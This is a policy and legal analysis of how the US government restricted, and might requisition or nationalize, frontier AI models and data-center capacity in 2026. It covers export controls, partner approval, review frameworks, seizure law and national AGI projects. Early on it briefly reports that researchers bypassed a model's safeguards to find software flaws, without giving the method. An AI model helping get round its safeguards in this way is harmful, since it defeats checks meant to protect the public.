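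Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic tested the method and found that several weaker models, including the freely downloadable Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it.

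A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable before its release. If so, cooperating in advance protected the company for three days.

#### The legal basis

A 2018 export control law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain technology abroad or transfers it to a foreign national in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the order became public, guessed that Commerce had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular activity. Commerce regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China. The letter that Reuters later saw relies on a different power in the same law, over emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters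 that Commerce had never used that power before.

The difficulty is that Fable's users receive only text, while the model's parameters stay in a data center. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also described the order as extending export controls from transfers of technology to the mere use of a model. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and the two sides settled within three weeks, apparently without a court ruling on the question.

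The answer could matter a great deal in a shortage. For example, the developer from the section on the Defense Production Act can run 2,000 instances and has sold 1,900 of them. If foreign customers hold half of those, a ban on foreign use would free 950. The Pentagon could then buy 500 at the ordinary price without a rated order. This would have much the same effect as priority, except that only foreign customers would lose access. The government would still have to move quickly, since American companies would want the freed instances too.

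Nothing suggests that officials intended this in June. They cut off everyone's access to two models, and the chips that had run them presumably went to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available.

#### The campaign to lift it

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the restrictions. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (Kelley, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 30 signers from industry and academia cited international competition and the need to repair flaws in networks. This may be the same letter at an earlier count.

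Commerce eased the controls in two stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to take steps against misuse of Fable (Nextgov, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). One of those steps was a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. Fable became available again on July 1, 19 days after the order.

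Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

When the controls ended, Anthropic published a list of commitments to the government, including earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This is the closest any public document from these months comes to promising the government a specific amount of compute. But Anthropic gave no figure, and testing and research are much narrower than the everyday work of a military or an intelligence agency.

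The same announcement did set a numerical limit on ordinary customers. Until July 7, many subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and after that they had to pay extra. Anthropic was rationing the model on its own initiative just as the government stopped restricting it.

### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead released a preview to a small group of partners. Wingrove and Metz wrote that the government had approved the partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that their participation had been "shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent a list. Sam Altman called the change "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a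 broad launch.

No one has reported a government order to OpenAI. The government may not have needed one, because OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's best models off the market within hours.

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration was taking over the choice of early users through a new program called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026) described it as a plan for a central body that would have to approve partners before any launch. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) treated it as already in force for both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar program. Both articles rely on CNBC's account, which came from one or two anonymous people, so it is hard to tell how much had changed by then.

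The White House answered that participation was "voluntary". That is compatible with much of the report, because a developer could be free to stay out of Gold Eagle and still need approval for every partner once it joined. However, the executive order refers only to developers collaborating with the government to choose partners, so a government veto would go beyond its text.

A veto would also give officials some influence over capacity. If they kept a list at 50 organizations instead of 200, the users on it, including the government, would probably get faster service. Officials could do this without mentioning chips, so outsiders would find it difficult to detect a capacity motive.

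### The August framework

On August 4, White House staff went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and its terms are known only from leaks.

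The leaked terms cover closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though the framework apparently defines neither condition clearly. A developer can submit a nearly finished version of such a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during those 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of who uses it, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right, this exclusion is the most far-reaching of all, since developers rely on their newest models for their own research and programming. For up to a month the government could have the best model in the country nearly to itself. But it would still have only as many instances as its testers needed, and the developer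 would use the remaining chips for other work.

The review depends on a planned release, so a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use may never have to submit it.

The framework does not cover open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Such restrictions would be impractical because nobody can take back parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. But as Nolan noted, the exemption means the framework does not cover the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, and some American companies fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

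### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics from different political camps have called the result, in effect, a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in late June, after the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The liberal Center for American Progress agreed and added that secret rules invite abuse, such as a president giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other party's.

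Lutnick's letter required a license before any foreign national could use the two Anthropic models, and threatened criminal penalties. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed to a request, however uneasily. Since August, a developer has been able, on paper, to submit a covered model, wait 30 days and release it over the government's objection, but none is publicly known to have tried.

The debate has mostly overlooked that an informal request can give the government the exclusion it wants while leaving the legal risk with the developer. The Defense Production Act protects a developer from customers' claims if it cuts them off to comply with an order. That protection probably doesn't extend to a developer that turns customers away because an official asked it to without invoking any law, so the developer would have to rely on whatever its contracts allow. A cautious developer might therefore prefer a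 formal order.

Most of the critics accept that the government should have some power to restrict models. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic, on the day it lost Fable, wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge. In August a group of senators asked the administration which agencies would decide whether a model is a security risk and how a developer could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers toward Chinese models.

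On October 13, when the framework was still secret, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December. Allies already had reason to wonder about their access. In early July, just after the export controls were lifted, the European Union was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos and using a specialized OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime.

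## Requisition of data centers and models

A requisition takes possession or control of property away from its owner. A developer that receives a priority order still runs its own data center but must serve the government first. After a requisition, officials decide what the machines do, and the owner can only claim compensation. US presidents had broad requisition power for less than three years in the 1950s. The narrower laws that remain deal with factories, communications networks and dams, and none clearly covers a running AI service.

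### The lapsed power in the Defense Production Act

Title II of the US *Defense Production Act of 1950* let the president requisition equipment and supplies, and the facilities needed to make, service or operate them. The president first had to determine that the property was needed for national defense, that the need was too urgent to wait or to be met from another source, and that the government had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms.

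AI servers are clearly equipment, and a data center is a facility for operating them. A model's parameters fit the wording less well, because a file is not obviously equipment or a supply. The third condition would have required the government to try to buy capacity, and probably to order it, before seizing anything.

Title II of the Defense Production Act, which authorized requisition, lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). Congress repealed it in 2009, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Defense Production Act of 1950*. The president can still use the Act to make a developer serve some customers before others, but no longer to take its data center.

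### The powers that remain

The 1973 US *Senate Report 93-549* counted 470 provisions of federal law that gave presidents extra powers in declared emergencies, including powers to seize property and control communications. Individually, the surviving laws are much more limited than that list suggests.

| Law | When it applies | What the president may take | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | In peace or war, after a company fails to fill an order for the armed forces | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" of that company | Perhaps a data center and its chips |
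| Industrial mobilization law | In war or when war is imminent, after a company refuses an order | Plants that make military supplies or could easily switch to them | A chip factory, but probably not a data center |
| Communications Act, section 706 | In war or under threat of war for wire networks, and in any national emergency for radio | Communications facilities | A data center's network links |
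| Federal Power Act | When the safety of the United States requires it | Power projects built under a federal license, mainly dams | Some data centers' electricity |

The Selective Service Act is the most promising of these for the government because it can be used in peacetime. Its seizure clause, in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission. The clause omits services, but the Pentagon might get around this by ordering a copy of the model on a disk, which looks more like an article. If the developer refused, the law would let the government seize and operate the developer's plant, but it has no provision for seizing the model's parameters.

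For an order above $25 million, the government must also notify Congress and wait 60 days in session. At $3 per chip-hour, $25 million rents about 950 chips for a year, enough for four instances of the 200-chip model. Any order large enough to matter would therefore trigger the wait. The law lets either house block such an order, but the Supreme Court struck down one-house vetoes in 1983. It is unclear whether the waiting period would survive without the veto.

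Price disputes can lead to seizure more easily under the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provisions, because a company risks seizure if it refuses to sell at a price that the department placing the order considers reasonable. The provisions apply to plants for manufacturing arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". A court would have to read "manufacturing" very broadly to include answering requests to an AI model.

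Section 706, in the text on govinfo, lets the president close a facility for wire communication, remove its equipment or let a government department use the facility. A data center sends its output over fiber-optic cables, so the government could argue that the whole building qualifies. The better reading is that only the cables and switches qualify, because the AI chips don't carry communications. The radio clause does not help the government much either. AI chips emit some radiation at radio frequencies, but the clause allows seizure only of radio stations and of devices that could guide a ship or aircraft from more than five miles away.

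None of these laws clearly covers model parameters. A separate statute lets the government use a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission and pay afterwards, but it does not cover trade secrets, the main legal protection for parameters. The government could take the building through ordinary eminent domain, which it uses to acquire land for bases and highways, but that power is poorly suited to taking the chips and the model.

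### The steel seizure case

A president who found these laws too narrow might claim the power to seize data centers under the Constitution itself. Harry Truman claimed such a power in April 1952, during the Korean War, when steelworkers were about to strike. He ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States, so little changed inside the mills.

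Truman could instead have ordered the strikers back to work for 80 days under the Taft–Hartley Act, a labor law passed over his veto, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. Title II was also still in force, but the government's lawyers considered its procedure too slow.

The government told the Supreme Court that the seizure was necessary to avert a national catastrophe. The mill owners answered that the order amounted to lawmaking, which the Constitution reserves for Congress. Black (1952), writing for a 6–3 majority in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, agreed with the owners. He found that no statute authorized the seizure and that the president's command of the armed forces did not let him take private property to keep production going at home.

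Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

1. **Congress has authorized the action.** The president's power is at its greatest.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. **The action conflicts with the will of Congress, express or implied.** The president's power is at its weakest.

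Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had already passed laws about seizing property and Truman had not followed them.

If Congress passed a law allowing the president to requisition data centers in an emergency, a seizure under it would fall in the first category, and any dispute with the owners would mostly be over compensation. Without such a law, the president would claim the second category, on the grounds that Congress has never addressed the seizure of AI systems and that letting a power lapse does not forbid its use. The owners would reply that Congress once granted a general requisition power, declined to renew it, later repealed it and kept only narrower laws with conditions attached. The owners' argument seems stronger, and it would put the seizure in the third category. Even Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*,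 which favors taking over AI companies, accepts the case as a limit on the president. Judges might allow the president more leeway if an attack were under way.

A court ruling against the government might come too late to help a developer. The government held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and then gave them back. It could return a data center in the same way, but officials could copy a model's parameters within hours. A judge could order them to delete the copy, but they would still know what they had learned from using it.

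### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. For a building or a stock of chips, just compensation is usually the market price or rent at the time of the taking.

Model parameters are harder to value. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that they probably lack the human authorship that copyright requires, so developers protect them as trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as private property under the Fifth Amendment. Musser calls the law uncertain and notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying.

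The fair payment would depend heavily on what officials did with their copy of the model. If they kept it secret and let the developer keep selling the model to everyone else, the payment might resemble a license fee. If they gave the copy to a rival, the developer could lose most of its advantage. Publishing the parameters would end their trade secret protection.

The use of an entire scarce service could be priced in very different ways. Suppose the government takes the imaginary fleet of 400,000 chips, which can run 2,000 instances of the 200-chip model, for a year. At $3 per chip-hour, the chips alone would rent for $10.5 billion. If desperate customers were paying ten times that for the model's work, the developer would ask for $105 billion. The government could answer that the price would not stay that high. If the price fell steadily by 71% over the year, one of the rates estimated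 earlier, the year's work would be worth about $60 billion.

Officials would also argue for excluding any price increase that their own demand had caused. The Supreme Court accepted that principle in a 1949 case about a tugboat the government had requisitioned during the Second World War. The developer could reply that banks and software companies had bid up the price. Congress could try to settle the matter with a formula, as it did for power projects. The Federal Power Act bases compensation for the owner of a seized project on "a reasonable profit in time of peace". Courts would still decide whether a formula gave the owner enough.

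A developer might have to wait years for the full sum. Under section 706, an owner who rejects the government's figure receives 75% of it and must sue for the rest. If officials set compensation at $10.5 billion, the developer would get about $7.9 billion while it sued for the other $97 billion.

The government might also have to pay for lost customers. During the Second World War the Army took over the Kimball laundry in Omaha for several years, so the company could not serve its regular customers. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that Kimball could recover for the damage to its customer routes as well as rent for the plant. An AI developer whose customers had moved to a rival would have a similar claim.

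### Seizing a working data center

Suppose the government seizes a building with 40,000 chips. A property company owns the building and a cloud company owns the chips. A developer rents the chips to run 200 instances of its best model for thousands of customers.

The Selective Service Act lets the government seize a facility belonging to a company that failed to fill an order, which is difficult to apply when a developer runs its model in a cloud company's data center. If the Pentagon orders the model from the developer and the developer refuses, the government cannot seize the data center under the Act because the developer does not own it. If the Pentagon places the order with the cloud company, that company can offer its chips but may have no right to supply the model. A new law could solve this by covering everyone with an interest in the data center, but the practical problems would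 remain.

A data center that runs a model contains a copy of its parameters, but officials who requisition the building might not be able to use that copy. The developer can encrypt the stored copy and keep the keys somewhere else. The working copy in the chips' memory disappears if someone cuts the power, and some recent chips can keep data encrypted even while processing it. A valid order could require the developer to hand over the keys, but the government would then again depend on the developer to comply.

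The government would also need the software that spreads each instance across 200 chips, schedules requests and recovers from failures. Some of this software may run in other buildings, along with the systems that check users' accounts. Free alternatives to the software exist, but engineers would have to adapt them to a model whose design the developer keeps secret.

Hardware at this scale breaks often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, training was interrupted roughly every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a building with 40,000 chips would have a failure about every 75 minutes. The people who know how to fix these failures work for the cloud company and the developer, and none of the surviving seizure laws lets the government force them to stay. Truman's approach of leaving the managers in place would help only if the staff were willing to work. The steelworkers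 had called off their strike and kept working under the government, but AI engineers might object more than anyone else.

The seized model would also stop improving. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier developer, predicts that a model obtained by compulsion would fall behind the frontier within about three months. Much of what a developer knows exists only in its researchers' heads, and the best of them can afford to leave. This is a strong argument against seizing a developer to stay ahead for years. It matters less to a government that needs the first human-level system for a six-month emergency, because the model could still do the work it did when it was seized. jhallard also expects researchers' bargaining power to shrink as developers automate their own research.

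A government that mainly wants chips could avoid most of these problems by giving the data center to a more cooperative developer. jhallard estimates that repurposing existing capacity could take weeks, if the new developer can run it. The government would then have that developer's model, which might be worse than the one it replaced.

The developer's existing customers would lose their service unless the developer found them capacity elsewhere. Some of their data, such as hospital records, might still be on the seized machines, and an order to take the chips would not give officials permission to read it. Customers probably could not recover their losses from the government. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused compensation to Omnia, a company that had lost a valuable contract for steel plate when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Court reasoned that the government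 had taken the steel and not the contract. The developer might be in the same position as Omnia, because it only rented computing time on the chips.

A rated order for the same 200 instances would avoid nearly all of this. The developer would keep the keys, software and engineers, and would continue to improve the model. The government would also have good reason to try an order first, because both plant-seizure laws apply only after a company has failed to comply with one. Requisition is more useful if the developer defies the order, or if it has never sold the model and can claim that the model is only for internal use.

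### Seizing to deny or control

A state needs much less to stop other people from using a model. Guards and an electrician could shut down the 200 instances in minutes, without keys or engineers. In a war or under threat of one, the president could use section 706 to close the building's network links, which would cut off customers while leaving the machines running.

A developer can run the same model in many buildings, some of them abroad, so closing one moves the work elsewhere. An order to the developer covers every copy. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter about Fable and Mythos led Anthropic to switch off both models everywhere, although the government had not seized any chips. Emil Michael of the Pentagon has since vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows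 Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Physical seizure is therefore mostly a fallback for when a developer ignores an order or an enemy might capture or break into a building.

Controlling how a model is used is harder than denying access to it, because officials who want to choose the customers or forbid certain tasks need staff who will carry out their instructions. The officials don't need to know how to run the model themselves, though, because the developer has a strong reason to cooperate if they can credibly threaten to turn off the power.

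Destroying property to keep it from an enemy can also cost a government less than requisitioning it. In December 1941 the US Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. It paid the oil companies for their fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals, and in 1952 the Supreme Court held that it did not owe compensation for them. A government could rely on that decision if it destroyed a data center to keep it out of enemy hands, but not if it took the data center to run its own work.

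## Nationalization and state-run AGI projects

A government that requisitions a data center is expected to give it back. Nationalization transfers ownership or lasting control to the state, so officials could keep deciding how to use the chips long after a shortage ends. The United States has not nationalized a frontier developer, but proposals for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI; roughly, human-level AI) have circulated in Washington since 2024. In 2026, President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman all discussed giving the public a share of the AI companies.

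### Four arrangements

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. People use it for at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the state does | Who decides how to use the inference capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | It buys or takes a developer and owns it outright. | Officials, or managers they appoint |
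| Soft nationalization | It gains growing control over a private developer through contracts, rules and pressure. | The developer, within limits that officials can tighten |
| Public-private consortium | It joins developers and cloud companies in a shared project. | A joint board, under an agreement on each member's share |
| State-built project | It hires researchers and assembles its own chips. | The agency that runs the project |

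A government can own most of a company without running it, and it can control a company's products without owning any of it. In 2009 the US government owned about 61% of General Motors but chose to leave the car business to its managers. In June 2026 it owned no part of Anthropic, but the Commerce Department took two of the company's models off the market with a single letter.

Soft nationalization can start with officials stationed at a developer's offices and extend to seats on its board, a veto over large customers, or a central office that decides who gets computing power. People who expect it to stop short of full nationalization point out that Google's and Microsoft's AI work is tied to businesses worth trillions of dollars. They also argue that a takeover would drive away private investment and that the government can get most of what it wants more cheaply.

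"Soft nationalization" seems to be an accurate description, but the term is too broad to help predict much. If an ordinary defense contract counts, soft nationalization began years ago. A more useful test is who gets the chips when a developer and the government both want them. There is no public evidence that the government has yet made a developer give up a large amount of capacity.

### Plans for a national project

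#### Aschenbrenner's prediction

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a frightening demonstration of an AI's ability to hack or to help make bioweapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside American AI companies. He thought the leading developers would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

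He did not expect literal nationalization. He thought the developers might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. The project would first use superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) to defend the country against new weapons and cyberattacks. The government would keep the military uses, and companies would pursue civilian ones once "the initial peril has passed".

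Aschenbrenner thought the state would get priority because the technology is dangerous, whether or not chips were scarce. He imagined the state-run project running a hundred million AGIs to automate AI research.

Some of what Aschenbrenner predicted has happened. In April 2026, roughly when he expected officials to become alarmed, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model drew the White House into decisions about who could use it. But the developers have not merged, and Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars. His deadline is at least a year away, and it will be hard to say whether he was right, because a "form of government AGI project" could be as loose as a large defense contract.

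#### The commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* similarly made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI its top recommendation. According to MeriTalk, the commission asked Congress to grant broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, and asked the Pentagon to give AI development a DX rating, the top priority under the Defense Production Act.

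The commissioners had in mind contracts with private companies, rather than the secret government laboratory the name suggests. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. By that description, the companies would keep their models and staff. The contracts would determine how much capacity the government got, and the DX rating would matter most in a shortage.

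Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objected that the commission had "threadbare evidence" for such a race. Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier, and one commissioner, Randall Schriver, called the timing helpful. DeepSeek's success showed that Chinese companies were better than many Americans had thought, but it did not establish the proposal's premise that the Chinese government was running a crash program to build AGI.

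Congress does not appear to have funded the program. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, has also been compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research.

#### A design for a state-run project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a project in which the government centralizes AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. The main safeguard is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a new model or to give an existing one wider permissions. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. An employee who objected on safety grounds could remain anonymous and have a representative argue the case.

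Staff would report on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, whenever the project increased its computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the delivery time for such messages from nine and a half hours to less than one.

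The design has seven such features, but none is a rule for dividing instances among users. The closest is a requirement for board-approved limits on AI systems that do the project's own research. A project that could run only 2,000 instances would immediately have to decide how to divide them between work on the next model and uses such as the military or public health. The board could make that decision too, but experts chosen to assess AI risk are not especially qualified to decide whether a vaccine should take priority over missile defense.

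#### Partnerships with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow gradually, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that the partnership could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or big technology companies.

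Allies would join partly to get advanced chips for training and large-scale inference, so the partners would need an explicit rule for sharing capacity. An ally that paid 10% of the costs might expect 200 of the project's 2,000 instances. If all the chips were in Texas, the ally would have to rely on a promise that an American president might break in an emergency. Its access would be much more secure if some of the chips were on its own soil.

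Forethought, a research organization that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, extends this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). One of its notes, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Another, *AGI and World Government*, considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI improves itself quickly enough. In that case, the partners' rules for sharing capacity would function more like a constitution than a supply contract, because they would affect how political power is divided.

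### Public stakes in AI companies

The debate in 2026 has been mostly about money. Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and use the proceeds to create a public wealth fund. Euronews (2026) reported that Altman asked to meet Sanders in early June and told him that he supported the principle but not the percentage. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes Trump as saying that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart".

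Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them, although no legal mechanism existed for doing so. A month later, Altman was floating the idea that leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds a 5% stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), which cited a *Financial Times* story. At OpenAI's $850 billion valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, and the 50% Sanders wanted would be worth about $425 billion.

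The government already held stakes in Intel and IBM. The libertarian Cato Institute counted 20 private companies in which the government had shares, warrants or special veto rights, though Fortune (2026) described that figure as contested. None of the plans for frontier developers seems to have produced a stake by early December.

#### What a shareholder controls

A 5% stake without votes would give the government no claim on capacity. Tech Policy Press presents small non-voting stakes as a way for the public to share in companies that benefit from government contracts, energy support or chips, without the government running them. With half of the voting shares, the government could probably choose most of the directors, but directors who supplied chips to the Pentagon below the market price could expect lawsuits from the other shareholders.

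A golden share might be more useful to officials. It has little or no financial value but lets its holder veto certain decisions. The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel, obtained in 2025, lets the president block the company from moving its headquarters or closing some plants. A similar share in an AI developer could let officials veto long-term sales of capacity to other customers.

State ownership could make the government less inclined to claim capacity. If the government took 400 instances from commercial customers, a state wealth fund that owned half the developer would lose half the profit on them. Treasury officials counting on that income might side with the banks and software companies against the Pentagon.

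#### Opposition and stronger demands

Ma (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill but conceded that the idea appealed even to conservatives. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that both plans could turn AI policy into a means of state control and that Sanders's plan raised the clearest legal concerns. One likely concern is compensation, because Sanders would collect the shares through a tax paid in stock, which the companies would probably call a taking of property without payment. Adam Thierer objects to soft as well as hard nationalization in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

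Some people in the industry took the possibility of nationalization seriously. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" AI developers (Fortune, 2026).

By the autumn, some demands went beyond taking stakes in AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that it should not belong to oligarchs. Readers took this as a call for a bailout, so three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he proposed giving the owners "$20 and bus fare", though the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay them much more in compensation.

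Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes a cheaper route to nationalization. If the two companies failed financially, the government would turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Investors might have little left to be compensated for. But both companies rent much of their computing power, so the government would get the models and perhaps the staff, but would still have to pay cloud companies for inference capacity or find its own chips.

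### How large a national project could be

The most detailed public estimate concerns training, not inference. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated that a US project could train a model with about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. They assumed ample money and political support, and did not predict or recommend such a project.

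The figure comes from two calculations. The first is based on the Apollo program, which at its peak took about 0.8% of US economic output, equivalent to $244 billion a year now. Three years of spending at that rate would buy enough chips to perform 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in a 100-day training run. The second assumes that Nvidia's sales keep growing at the same pace and that the project gathers most of the AI chips in the country. It would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, which could perform about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 100 days.

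All these chips in one place would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this power if the government used the Defense Production Act to speed up equipment orders. They also suggested using the Act to requisition power from nearby plants, but the Act no longer allows this.

#### From training to inference

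If a training run were literally this large, it would leave almost no chips for running existing models. Hospitals, banks and the military would lose their AI service for 100 days. A real project would presumably keep many chips out of the run.

Once training ended, 27 million chips could run 135,000 instances of the hypothetical model that needs 200 chips, or 3.4 million of the one that needs 8. With only 30% of the chips, the government could still run about 40,000 instances of the larger model. Aschenbrenner's hundred million AGIs would fit on all 27 million chips only if each needed about a quarter of a chip.

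The state in the earlier examples wanted 5,000 instances of the 200-chip model. Running them would take less than 4% of these chips, and the state could get that capacity through a contract or a priority order. A government that only wants to be served first has little reason to nationalize anything. It would need another reason for a national project, such as wanting to decide what the model may do or to keep others from having it.

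#### What has changed since the estimate

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend nearly as much on capital projects in a quarter as Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project would in a year. With that budget, the government could not outbuild the industry and would have to take over chips that companies already had.

Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the country's chips would give the project four to five times as much computing power as the largest private one. The gain would be substantial, but it would happen only once. If the leading company's fleet grew 3.4 times a year, the worldwide rate mentioned earlier, it would match the pooled total in about 14 months without any government project.

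Berg and Ho mention three other reasons the estimate could be wrong. A war over Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, could prompt such a project and also cut off its supply of chips. Buying chips so quickly would raise their price. Developers also usually work up to a much larger training run through a series of smaller ones, which take time no matter how many chips they have.

China could attempt something similar with less computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that China would keep about 12% of the world's AI computing power and combine it in a single national effort.

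### Security, safety and democratic authority

The case for a national project depends heavily on the risk that models will be stolen. Anyone who copies a model's parameters gets the product of a training run that cost billions of dollars. Aschenbrenner argues that no startup can keep the parameters from Chinese intelligence, and that protecting them will take extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring and government guards at the data centers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a research organization, that stopping the best-equipped states from stealing models may be impossible without government help.

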